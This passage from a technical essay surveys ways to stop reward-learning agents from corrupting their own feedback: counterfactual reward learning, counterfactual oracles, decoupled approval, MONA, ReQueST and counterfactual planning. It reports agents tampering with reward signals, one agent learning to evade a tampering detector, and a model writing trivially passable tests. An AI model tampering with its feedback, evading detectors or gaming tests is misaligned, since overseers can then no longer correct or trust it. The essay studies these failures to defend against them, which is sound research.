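$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} w(\tilde h^{(j)})\; RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid \tilde d^{(j)}_{1:k}).$$

McGill University's *Off-Policy Learning* (2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the same derivation for estimating the value of one policy from episodes of another. The only condition is that the proposal must have some chance of taking every action the default policy might take. The proposal can also take actions the default policy never would, in which case the numerator is zero and the simulation gets zero weight.

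The estimate is right on average, but it can vary a great deal. The weights average one, yet a history that is ten times as likely under the default policy as under the proposal counts ten times. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of $N$. This weighted average has a small bias, which disappears as $N$ grows, and McGill University's slides report that in practice it usually varies far less. A rough measure of what uneven weights cost is the effective sample size,

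$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

which equals $N$ if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single weight dwarfs the rest.

### Five moves in the right order

An invented example shows what importance sampling can and cannot do for a random default policy. Suppose that in the grid of rocks and diamonds the default policy makes five moves, each north, south, east or west with equal probability. The user corrects the reward function only if the walker makes five particular moves in one exact order. The chance of this is $(1/4)^5 = 1/1{,}024$. With the correction, a diamond in the goal area is worth +1, and without it −1. (The walk in this example never touches the weights.)

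The proposal policy depends on a coin toss before the first move. On heads it makes the five right moves, and on tails it picks one of the other 1,023 sequences at random. Half the simulations therefore contain the user's feedback. The default policy produces the right sequence with probability 1/1,024 and the proposal policy with probability 1/2, so each simulation with feedback has a weight of 1/512. Each of the others has a weight of 1,023/512, or almost 2. Feedback therefore carries 1/2 × 1/512 = 1/1,024 of the total weight, about 0.1%, which is the same share as under the default policy.

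The diamond's counterfactual value is 1/1,024 − 1,023/1,024 ≈ −0.998. The two rocks together are worth about +2, so the agent fetches the rocks. The table compares four ways of estimating the diamond's value from 10,000 simulations. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in each estimate.

| Method | Simulations with feedback | Value on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
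| Simulate the default policy itself | about 10 | −0.998 | 0.0006 |
| Proposal with weights, divided by $N$ | about 5,000 | −0.998 | 0.01 |
| Proposal with weights, divided by their sum | about 5,000 | −0.998 | 0.00004 |
| Proposal without weights | about 5,000 | 0 | 0.01 |

The third method is 16 times as accurate as plain simulation, so it needs about 1/256 as many simulations for the same accuracy. The second is only 1/16 as accurate as plain simulation, because its estimate varies with the number of tails, each of which counts almost double. The effective sample size depends only on the weights and is about 5,000 for both methods, so it doesn't show that one is more accurate than plain simulation and the other less.

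Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, study when such estimates of a small probability $p$ can be trusted. Plain simulation is reliable only when $N$ times $p$ is large. With 1,024 simulations of the random walk, the average number of successes is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. For importance sampling to work, $N$ times the event's probability under the proposal must be large, and with the coin it easily is. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, automate the search for a good proposal. To estimate how often an autonomous system will fail when failures are extremely rare, they train the proposal to steer simulations towards failures and use weights to recover the true frequency.

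The goal in that work is to measure how rare failures are, so the weights should not make them look common. In reward learning, rarity is a problem because a user's correction matters no less when it is rare. With the weights applied, importance sampling reduces the computation needed but does not change the default policy's coverage.

### Dropping the weights, or walking for longer

In the last row of the table, the value of the diamond rises from −0.998 to 0, and it would be positive if the proposal found the user slightly more than half the time. But an agent that omits the weights is using the proposal as its default policy. Its learning process is still uninfluenceable if the proposal is fixed in advance, and this default policy may well be better, but it is no longer random. The designers have decided where the imagined agent goes, so they need to defend that choice as they would for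 the safe policy that walks straight to the user. If they train the proposal to bring in feedback, as Corso and colleagues train theirs to bring about failures, it is under optimization pressure and may learn to pester or flatter people in the imagined world. If the agent keeps the weights, this training affects only the accuracy of the estimate.

Everitt and Hutter gave the idea of focusing the simulations only half a sentence in 2018, so it is unclear whether they meant focusing with or without weights. Focusing with weights is the standard technique, but it doesn't address the shortage of relevant data that prompted the suggestion. Focusing without weights helps with that shortage, but the default policy is then no longer random.

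A longer imagined life is a more straightforward remedy. If the walker returns to its starting square after every five moves and tries again, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1{,}023}{1{,}024}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.62.$$

If the user's correction lasts, the diamond is worth 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 after these 5,000 moves, and the agent fetches it. About 710 tries are enough to make the value positive. But designers would have to change Everitt and Hutter's formula to give a short plan such a long imagined past. The method also quickly becomes impractical as feedback requires more exact moves. With ten instead of five, the chance per try would be about one in a million, and reaching 62% would take about a million tries. A city government that acted at random would be very unlikely ever to propose a tram line, which takes far more than ten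 right moves.

A long horizon also makes importance sampling less efficient, because the weight is a product with one factor for every step. Suppose the proposal is only mildly biased towards the user. At each step it takes the most promising direction with probability 1/2 and each of the other three with probability 1/6. The default policy takes every direction with probability 1/4, so each step multiplies the weight by 1/2 or 3/2. The average squared factor is 1.25, so the effective sample size after $k$ steps is roughly $N/1.25^k$ for $N$ simulations. With 10,000 simulations, it is about 1,070 after ten steps. After 50 steps, about 70,000 simulations are needed for an effective sample size of one.

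Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that a less pessimistic rule holds in a fairly general setting. The number of simulations needed is about $\exp(D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the target distribution. Here $D$ is 0.13 per step, so the rule gives about 700 simulations for 50 steps and 480,000 for 100. The growth is slower but still exponential.

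The reason is that most simulations end up with almost no weight. One that takes the favoured direction in exactly 25 of its 50 steps has a weight of $0.75^{25} \approx 0.00075$. The average weight is still one because rare simulations have enormous weights. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance grows exponentially with the horizon, with exponential lower and upper bounds. The estimate is correct on average, but it converges to zero with probability 1 as the horizon grows.

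The agent can reduce this problem in the 2021 version of the counterfactual scheme. The score for each step there depends only on imagined events up to that step, so the agent can leave out the ratios for later steps, which average one anyway. This may not be enough, because *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error of estimators shortened in this way can still grow like $2^H$ for a horizon of $H$ steps, and that dividing by the sum of the weights does not avoid this.

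Another approach applies importance weights to states instead of whole histories. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which this substantially reduced the variance, and *Understanding the Curse of Horizon* shows that it can reduce the growth from exponential to polynomial. The approach suits the grid, where the two weights are part of the state and contain everything the agent needs from the past. It is less suited to a reward predictor that trains on the whole record of feedback, because the state would have to include that record and two simulations would almost never share a state.

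### Erasing answers at random

The randomness so far has been imaginary, but designers can also randomise real events, so that some episodes unfold as they would under the default policy. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) uses this to make a safer oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may favour self-fulfilling ones. If it announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

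In Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a separate device occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. The oracle receives a score only in those cases. Let $E$ be the erasure, $\varepsilon$ its probability, $F$ the quantity to predict and $x$ the oracle's answer. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected score is

$$-\varepsilon\; \mathbb{E}\big[(x - F)^2 \mid E\big],$$

and the best answer is $x = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average value of $F$ when nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing from its effect on readers, since it has no readers whenever its score counts. People still read most of its answers, and a warning can then prevent the thing it predicts. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the design as a pair of linked worlds, an actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer.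 The actual world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions disappears.

This is importance sampling with a single step. The default policy is "always erase", and the real policy erases with probability $\varepsilon$, so an erased answer has a weight of $1/\varepsilon$ and an answer that people have read has a weight of zero. Armstrong can leave out the factor $1/\varepsilon$ because multiplying every score by the same number does not change the best answer. The cancellation in the derivation also matters more here than in simulation, because nobody knows the probabilities with which the real world responds, while the designers know how often their device erases.

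The city could treat AIgov in the same way. In one month out of a hundred, chosen at random, the default policy would actually run the city, and only the feedback from those months would train the reward predictor. Residents would give real feedback under the default policy, so AIgov would not have to work out what they would have typed. But the default policy would now have to be safe to carry out, which rules out random control of the water supply. One month can also affect the next, whereas separate questions to an oracle need not affect each other. If AIgov flatters residents in May and the default policy is chosen to run in June, the June feedback comes from flattered residents. Running the default policy so seldom also makes rare feedback rarer. If the default policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the relevant feedback and runs in one episode out of 100, the designers will wait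 102,400 episodes on average to see it.

Even the oracle's isolation requires that people read no other oracle's answers. If two organisations run such systems and erase answers independently, each oracle will usually be scored when people have read the other's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a variant in which answers disappear only in the world the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The oracle then has to predict what would happen if an answer went unread, and like a counterfactual reward learner, it has to make that prediction from a model.

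### Asking experts about actions nobody took

Importance sampling cannot provide information about an action that never occurs in the data. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, want to evaluate a new treatment policy from the records of patients treated under an old one, without trying the new policy on anyone. Where the old policy never gave a certain treatment, they propose asking clinicians what would have happened if the patient had received it.

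Adding these answers to the records as if they were extra patients can distort the estimate of a policy's value. The paper's example has two equally common kinds of patient. One kind has an outcome of 1 and the other 0, whatever the treatment, so every policy is worth 0.5. The records contain one patient of each kind, both given treatment A. An expert correctly says that the first patient would also have had an outcome of 1 with treatment B. If the analyst enters this answer as a third patient, two of the three patients now have an outcome of 1, and the estimate for a new policy is 2/3.

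Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each patient's weight between what happened and what the expert says would have happened, so that the patient still counts once. For a patient in state $s$ who received treatment $a$ with outcome $r$, the estimate is

$$\hat v = w^a \rho^a r + \sum_{\tilde a \neq a} w^{\tilde a} \rho^{\tilde a} g^{\tilde a}, \qquad \rho^{x} = \frac{\pi_e(x \mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(x \mid s)}.$$

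The shares $w$ add up to one, $g^{\tilde a}$ is the expert's answer about treatment $\tilde a$, and $\pi_e$ is the new policy. The denominator $\pi_{b^+}(x \mid s)$ is the old policy's probability of treatment $x$ after the analyst redistributes each patient's weight among the treatments the record or the expert covers. The estimate is right on average if the experts are right on average and if the record or the experts cover every treatment the new policy might give. Ordinary importance sampling requires the old policy to have given every such treatment.

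Tang and Wiens tested the method on a simulator of sepsis patients, with 50 sets of 1,000 episodes and outcomes between −1 and 1. Ordinary importance sampling had a typical error of 0.113 and an effective sample size of 77. With perfect annotations for every untaken action, the error fell to 0.013 and the effective sample size rose to 994. Adding the same annotations as new episodes gave an error of 0.128, which is worse than using no annotations. Tang and Wiens consider it more realistic for annotations to describe what would follow under the old policy instead of the new one. Those annotations gave an error of 0.070, which a correction reduced to 0.028. All the annotations came from the simulator, sometimes with added noise, and they leave the question of how well real clinicians would annotate to future experiments.

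Their annotations estimate the results of a treatment, whereas feedback to a counterfactual reward learner shows what people value, but both concern situations that did not occur. Asking for such feedback is a better use of the agent's imagined world than reweighting its random walks. If the user in the five-move example could comment on rocks and diamonds from across the grid, every simulated walk would contain the correction. The warning about double counting also applies. If AIgov's default policy asked the residents of one district three hypothetical questions each and everybody else none, a reward predictor that gave every answer equal weight would count that district's views several times over.

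## The case for learning from the feedback actually received

Any default policy requires the designers to decide in advance what the agent would have asked. An agent that actually asked people questions would not need this. When AIgov began to consider a tram line, it could ask the residents about trams and learn from their answers. But an agent that can ask for feedback can also influence it, so the designers have to remove the incentive to manipulate people in some other way.

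### Direct Bayesian learning

An ordinary reward learner maximises the output of its reward predictor, which gives it a reason to interfere with the predictor's training. One way to address this is to have the agent maximise the intended reward function itself. Everitt and Hutter call such an agent a direct learner. It does not know the intended function, so it assigns a probability to each candidate and treats people's feedback as evidence. A well-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The agent infers a person's reward function from the person's actions, typically assuming that those actions roughly maximise it.

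In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a version named the integrated Bayesian reward predictor, which makes these probabilities part of the agent's general belief $\xi$ about the world. With $\dot R$ for a candidate reward function, the value of a course of events is

$$RP^\xi_t(ao_{1:k} \mid d_{1:k}) = \sum_{\dot R} \xi(\dot R \mid aod_{1:k})\, \dot R(ao_{1:k}).$$

The agent combines this predictor with the dynamic reward function, which trains on simulated future feedback. With a lookup table as the predictor, the same combination led the agent to write its own rewards. A Bayesian agent has no such plan available, because for every policy $\pi$

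$$\sum_{aod_{t:k}} \xi(aod_{t:k} \mid aod_{<t}, do(\pi_t = \pi))\; \xi(\dot R \mid aod_{1:k}) = \xi(\dot R \mid aod_{<t}).$$

The proof for the counterfactual agent uses the same identity. The agent can expect to learn something, but it cannot expect to become more convinced of one particular answer, because it would then already be more convinced. Like a knowledge seeker, it would learn nothing from its own fake submissions.

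The same reasoning leads the agent to ask useful questions without being told to. Suppose the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely to be the right career, and collecting the object for the right career is worth 10. The mother names the right career nine times in ten and the father seven times in ten. (Figures here and in later examples are illustrative unless a source is named.) If the child asks nobody, it can expect 5. Asking the father raises this to 7, and asking the mother raises it to 9. If the child first bribes the mother to say "banker", it learns nothing from her answer and can expect only 5, minus the bribe.

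The agent also considers the stakes. If the stethoscope is worth only 1, as in the original gridworld, the child should take the money even if the mother says "doctor", because a one-in-ten chance of 10 is better than a nine-in-ten chance of 1. Her answer cannot change the child's plan, so the child doesn't ask her.

Everitt and Hutter prove that an integrated Bayesian agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its feedback, using the same test they apply to the counterfactual agent. The test compares policies with identical behaviour, which they concede is somewhat contrived here, since an agent with better feedback would normally use it to act better. In general, the agent prefers the policy that yields more informative feedback, which is often but not always the policy that does not corrupt the feedback.

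In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user's corrections goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained a source that the learner knew to be unreliable, information from that source would not change its mind. Everitt and Hutter need much the same assumptions for this learner as for the counterfactual agent, and they warn that wanting more information could lead it to forceful questioning.

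### Specifying how feedback depends on people's wishes

The child could use its mother's answer only because it knew how often she was right. In general, a direct learner needs a prior probability for each candidate reward function and a likelihood, the probability of each piece of feedback if that candidate is the intended one. Everitt and Hutter consider both critical because a small mistake in either can change what the agent infers.

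An agent can usually correct a poor model of the world by comparing its predictions with what happens, but it cannot correct the likelihood this way because it never observes the intended reward. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils and asks its supervisor a suggestive question that almost anyone would answer with "paper clips". One would expect a hundred such answers whether the supervisor wanted paper clips or wanted pencils and was led by the wording, so more answers to the same question cannot separate the two explanations. Feedback about other situations helps only if the designers have specified how it relates to people's wishes.

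Suppose the designers assume that people name what they want nine times in ten, however the robot phrases the question. If the robot starts from even odds and asks a suggestive question, it is 90% sure of paper clips after one answer and about 99% sure after two, when it should have stayed at 50%. Under its own model, the robot has no incentive to mislead itself, because it expects either answer with equal probability. But it also has no reason to avoid the suggestive question, which seems as informative as a neutral one.

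One proposal derives the likelihood from the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they are more likely to choose an action the better it serves their aims. The assumption can work for feedback that people give freely. As Everitt and Hutter point out, it doesn't describe feedback that the agent has tampered with, because nobody chose that feedback in pursuit of an aim. The designers would have to anticipate how the agent might tamper and specify what the data would look like in each case. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative.

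The counterfactual scheme avoids the problem by having the agent infer the feedback that people would have given under the default policy. The agent can observe how the user actually changes the implemented reward function, learn what causes those changes, and apply the same causal model to the imagined world. The algorithm for the grid also infers the user's intention, but it uses the inference to predict corrections, and real corrections can show whether such predictions are accurate.

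This saves the designers less work than it may seem, because a reward predictor still has to turn the imagined feedback into an evaluation. Any way of doing so assumes something about how people's answers relate to their wishes, and a simple assumption is good enough only if the default policy avoids questions like the robot's.

### The corruption test

Full Bayesian reasoning is often intractable, and engineers like to build systems from separate components. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider an agent whose reward predictor has its own belief, $\hat\xi$, which may be much more naive than the agent's. If the predictor treats every entry on AIgov's form as genuine, the agent again has an incentive to submit fake ones.

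The corruption test removes the incentive by restricting the policies the agent may choose. It permits a policy $\pi$ only if every candidate reward function satisfies

$$\hat\xi(\dot R \mid aod_{<t}) = \sum_{aod_{t:k}} \xi(aod_{t:k} \mid aod_{<t}, do(\pi_t = \pi))\; \hat\xi(\dot R \mid aod_{1:k}).$$

The left side is the predictor's current belief. The right side is the belief that the agent, with its better knowledge, expects the predictor to reach under the policy. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to the residents wanting a tram. If AIgov thinks an honest survey is equally likely to move this to 0.9 or 0.1, the expected belief is still 0.5, so AIgov is allowed to hold the survey. It is not allowed to flood the form, because that would certainly move the probability to 0.99.

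Everitt and Hutter prove that the test removes the direct incentive to corrupt feedback, but their theorem uses a stricter condition, that the belief must stay the same on average for each sequence of actions and observations. The simpler test would let the chess-playing agent play to lose, because swapping its two reward functions before the coin toss still leaves each with a probability of one half.

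The test can also rule out honest learning. If AIgov has already worked out that the residents want a tram, it can foresee that an honest survey will raise the predictor's belief to 0.9, so the survey fails for the same reason as the fakes. Not asking the residents leaves the belief at 0.5, so it passes. The more the agent knows, the fewer informative policies it may choose, and Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent able to predict the predictor's beliefs perfectly might have no permitted policy.

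They suggest comparing the expected belief with what it would be under a default policy, instead of with the present belief. If the default policy is to hold an ordinary survey, the expected belief in the tram under that policy is 0.9. An honest survey now passes, while flooding the form and staying silent both fail. But the method was supposed to work without a default policy, and with this change the designers are again choosing which questions the agent would have asked.

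### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design that needs neither a likelihood nor a default policy. A supervisor judges how desirable an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent can choose the action with the highest approval at each step without looking ahead. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

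If an agent asks permission, so that a supervisor rates each action before the agent takes it, the action cannot distort its own rating. Drawing the action to be rated separately from the action taken gives much the same protection without making the agent wait for the rating.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for one kind of tampering, in which the state $s'$ that follows the agent's action adds a fixed amount $c_{s'}$ to the feedback, whatever the question was. Let $k$ be the action in the question and $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true approval of it in state $s$. A policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to make well-rated actions more likely, then has the average update

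$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into two factors because the action taken, which leads to $s'$, is independent of the action in the question. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one. This leaves the update the agent would have made without tampering.

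Suppose an agent either works, which has an approval of 1, or presses a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. It does each half the time. An ordinary learner gets feedback of 1 after working and 10 after pressing, so it learns to press. With decoupling, pressing the button raises the feedback about both actions equally. The feedback averages 6 for questions about working and 5 for questions about pressing, so the agent learns to work.

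The proof fails for actions that raise the feedback only on themselves, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing. If the button adds 10 only to answers about pressing, and the agent presses it with probability $p$, those answers average $10p$ while answers about working stay at 1. The agent then learns to press if $p$ is above 0.1 and to work if $p$ is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can tolerate such actions as long as the agent rarely takes them, but leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

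They tested the method on *REALab*, a platform their group had built for the purpose. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) objected that simulated environments normally deliver feedback through a channel the agent cannot alter. In REALab, the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks in a three-dimensional room, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings.

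In the main task, small apples in a large room were worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door was worth 10, and taking it ended the episode. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from people. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
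|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

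The agent with secure feedback gained nothing by moving the blocks, so the 6% of episodes in which it tampered were presumably accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from short-sighted approval. Agents that asked about the action they were taking didn't go looking for blocks, but they threw one when they came across it. Decoupling removed most of this tampering in the policy-gradient version and about half of it in the Q-learning version. The Q-learning version also needed an importance-sampling correction for how often the agent asked about each action. Without it, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes.

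Punishing tampering is risky because an agent can learn to evade the detector. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval helps with coverage because the agent asks about actions it might take in its current situation. Once AIgov's policy gives the tram line some probability, the agent will eventually ask the supervisor about it. But the supervisor has to judge an action that nobody has taken and predict where it would lead, and the guarantees assume that the supervisor does this accurately.

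Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later applied short-sighted approval to language models in *MONA*. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, so the model's reward for writing the tests doesn't depend on whether its code later passes them. The model trained this way scored lower on its own tests than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

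The approval in this method concerns the action the agent takes, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has the incentive decoupling was meant to remove, which is to mislead the approver within a single step. They also accept that the agent will perform worse, because it will not learn a good strategy if the overseer cannot see its merits in advance. For that reason they advised against training the systems of early 2025 this way and offered the method for much more capable ones.

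### Asking about imagined behaviour

Another way to protect the feedback is to finish learning before the agent acts, but designers must then usually guess which situations will matter. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method, ReQueST, that makes up the situations instead. ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imagined episodes, has a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains several neural networks to predict the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions, and an agent acts on them only after that.

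ReQueST looks for four kinds of episode:

- those on which the networks disagree most;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which expose behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger;
- those least like anything the person has already labelled.

Each episode $\tau$ maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ is the score for one of these aims, $p(\tau)$ is the episode's probability under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the episode must be. This resembles a knowledge-seeking policy that aims to reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the reward, except that real people answer its questions.

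In one experiment the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal, but the test began in the opposite corner, near the trap. Two comparison methods got feedback only on episodes run from the training corner, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of the tests. ReQueST generated hypothetical positions near the trap, learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and produced an agent that never entered one. In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward stood in for the person giving feedback.

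*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with human contractors. Twenty of them spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena with three apples, and the system learned its model of the environment from this exploration. One contractor then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to show how good the behaviour was from moment to moment. A programmed bonus for eating apples supplemented the curves.

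In an arena without walls, the agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent learned to eat all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. Overall, ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, and contractors' mistakes caused all of its falls during training. In another arena, movable blocks carried the reward signal, as in REALab. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to keep the reading high and hardly performed the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do it.

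Coverage still depended on which clips people saw. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with three simple labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips, which came from random actions, showed it eating one. The model of the environment also limits coverage, since a model that has learned nothing about trams cannot generate a convincing scene with one. People must also recognise danger when they see it, and Rahtz and colleagues doubt that people will recognise tampering by much more capable systems.

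### Holtman's criticism and counterfactual planning

Direct learning and counterfactual reward learning are both meant to be uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues. Koen Holtman, who designed the oracle whose answers vanish only in its planning world, doubts that this is the right goal. A learning process could settle, whatever happens, on a reward function that counts how often the teacher smiles. The agent cannot change what it will learn, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Holtman thinks a useful definition would have to treat the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, and that the current mathematical approach is probably a dead end.

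A defender could reply that the drugging agent has a bad reward function, not a faulty way of learning one. Everitt and Hutter make the same distinction, saying that their principles prevent tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward function. The reply is correct, but it implies that an uninfluenceable agent may still manipulate people to earn reward, as long as it doesn't do so to influence which reward function it learns. A default policy does not prevent this if the people consulted under it would have praised smiling and the reward predictor interprets their praise literally.

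Holtman also expects an agent to behave wastefully or unsafely if it assumes it cannot influence the reward function when it clearly can, but he did not find a simple, clear example. The robot that asks a suggestive question and treats the answers as evidence of a fixed wish may be one. He would rather look first for safeguards in the agent's real surroundings, and build assumptions into its beliefs only where those surroundings don't provide enough.

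In his own design, counterfactual planning, the agent learns a model of the real world and then builds a second model, the planning world, which is deliberately wrong about the agent's situation. It finds the action that would be best in the planning world and performs that action in the real one. One application is a terminal through which people can revise the agent's reward function while it runs. If the reward function can never change in the planning world, the agent can gain nothing there by influencing the people at the terminal.

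Counterfactual reward learning therefore uses imagined feedback to judge real events, whereas counterfactual planning applies the feedback actually received to imagined events. An agent with Holtman's terminal needs no default policy and cannot disregard a correction, because each new reward function takes effect as soon as it arrives. Holtman says that the method suppresses strong direct incentives but may leave indirect ones. The method also gives the agent no reason to learn more about what people want, a fault that Everitt and Hutter find in the stationary reward function. Because the agent plans as if its reward function will never change, it has nothing to gain by asking the residents about trams.

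## Whether an agent can seek information without distorting it or doing harm

To learn what residents think of a tram line, AIgov has to do something that prompts them to say so, either in the real city or in a simulated one. If it carries out an exploratory policy in the real city, it may do irreversible harm, for instance by draining a reservoir to see whether residents object. If the exploratory policy is only a default policy, AIgov avoids this harm because it only simulates the policy. But if the policy would have frightened or misled people, their fear or false beliefs distort the simulated feedback, and AIgov adopts whatever goal that feedback implies.

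Every proposal risks distorting the information the agent seeks. The risk of harm matters most for agents that learn from the feedback they actually receive, and for schemes in which the default policy occasionally runs the city for a month.

### Exploring a world with traps

Theories of reinforcement learning often assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and cannot rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These agents are asymptotically optimal in every such environment, judged against the best value still attainable from their current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, because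 nothing it could do there would help. The paper also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to near-maximal reward forever.

Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of action would bring the event about with at least some probability $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing much of its power to act. The theorem applies equally to other events, such as AIgov poisoning the water supply.

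The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it has carried out some plan $n-1$ times and never does so again. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the $n$th attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience cannot distinguish the two. If it never makes the $n$th attempt, it falls short of the best attainable value in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The agent must therefore repeat every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If a plan brings about the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of avoiding it through $N$ separate attempts is at most

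$$(1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

which approaches zero. With $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$, it is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

The result includes no time limit, and it depends on how little the agent can rule out. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tested this, so he could not have been asymptotically optimal. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal either, and it may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. But if it gives 0 at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the first action even if the second has since begun to give 1.

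The theorem covers some agents that explore by seeking knowledge, including Inq, the agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It does not directly cover a pure knowledge seeker, which has no reward to optimise. Such an agent tries to avoid traps, but it may still enter one it has no evidence about.

Cohen and colleagues list simulated exploration as one existing approach to safety, and give driving agents as an example. A default policy is attractive here mainly because it is only simulated, but a simulated disaster can still distort the feedback. If the default policy would have poisoned the water in its second month, the last ten months of a year's feedback would come from sick residents. AIgov would then plan the real city around what residents would want in an emergency that never happened.

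### Letting a human do the exploring

Another approach is to let the agent decide how often to explore and a human decide how. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent called BoMAI that works in separate episodes. Before each episode, it calculates the expected information gain, $\text{IG}$, from letting a human mentor choose every action until the episode ends. This covers what it would learn about the world and about the mentor's own policy. The mentor then takes over with probability

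$$p_{\text{exp}} = \min\{1,\; \eta\,\text{IG}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designers choose. With $\eta = 0.1$, the mentor takes over for certain if the agent expects to learn ten bits or more, and one time in five if it expects to learn two. In all other episodes the agent maximises its reward for that episode.

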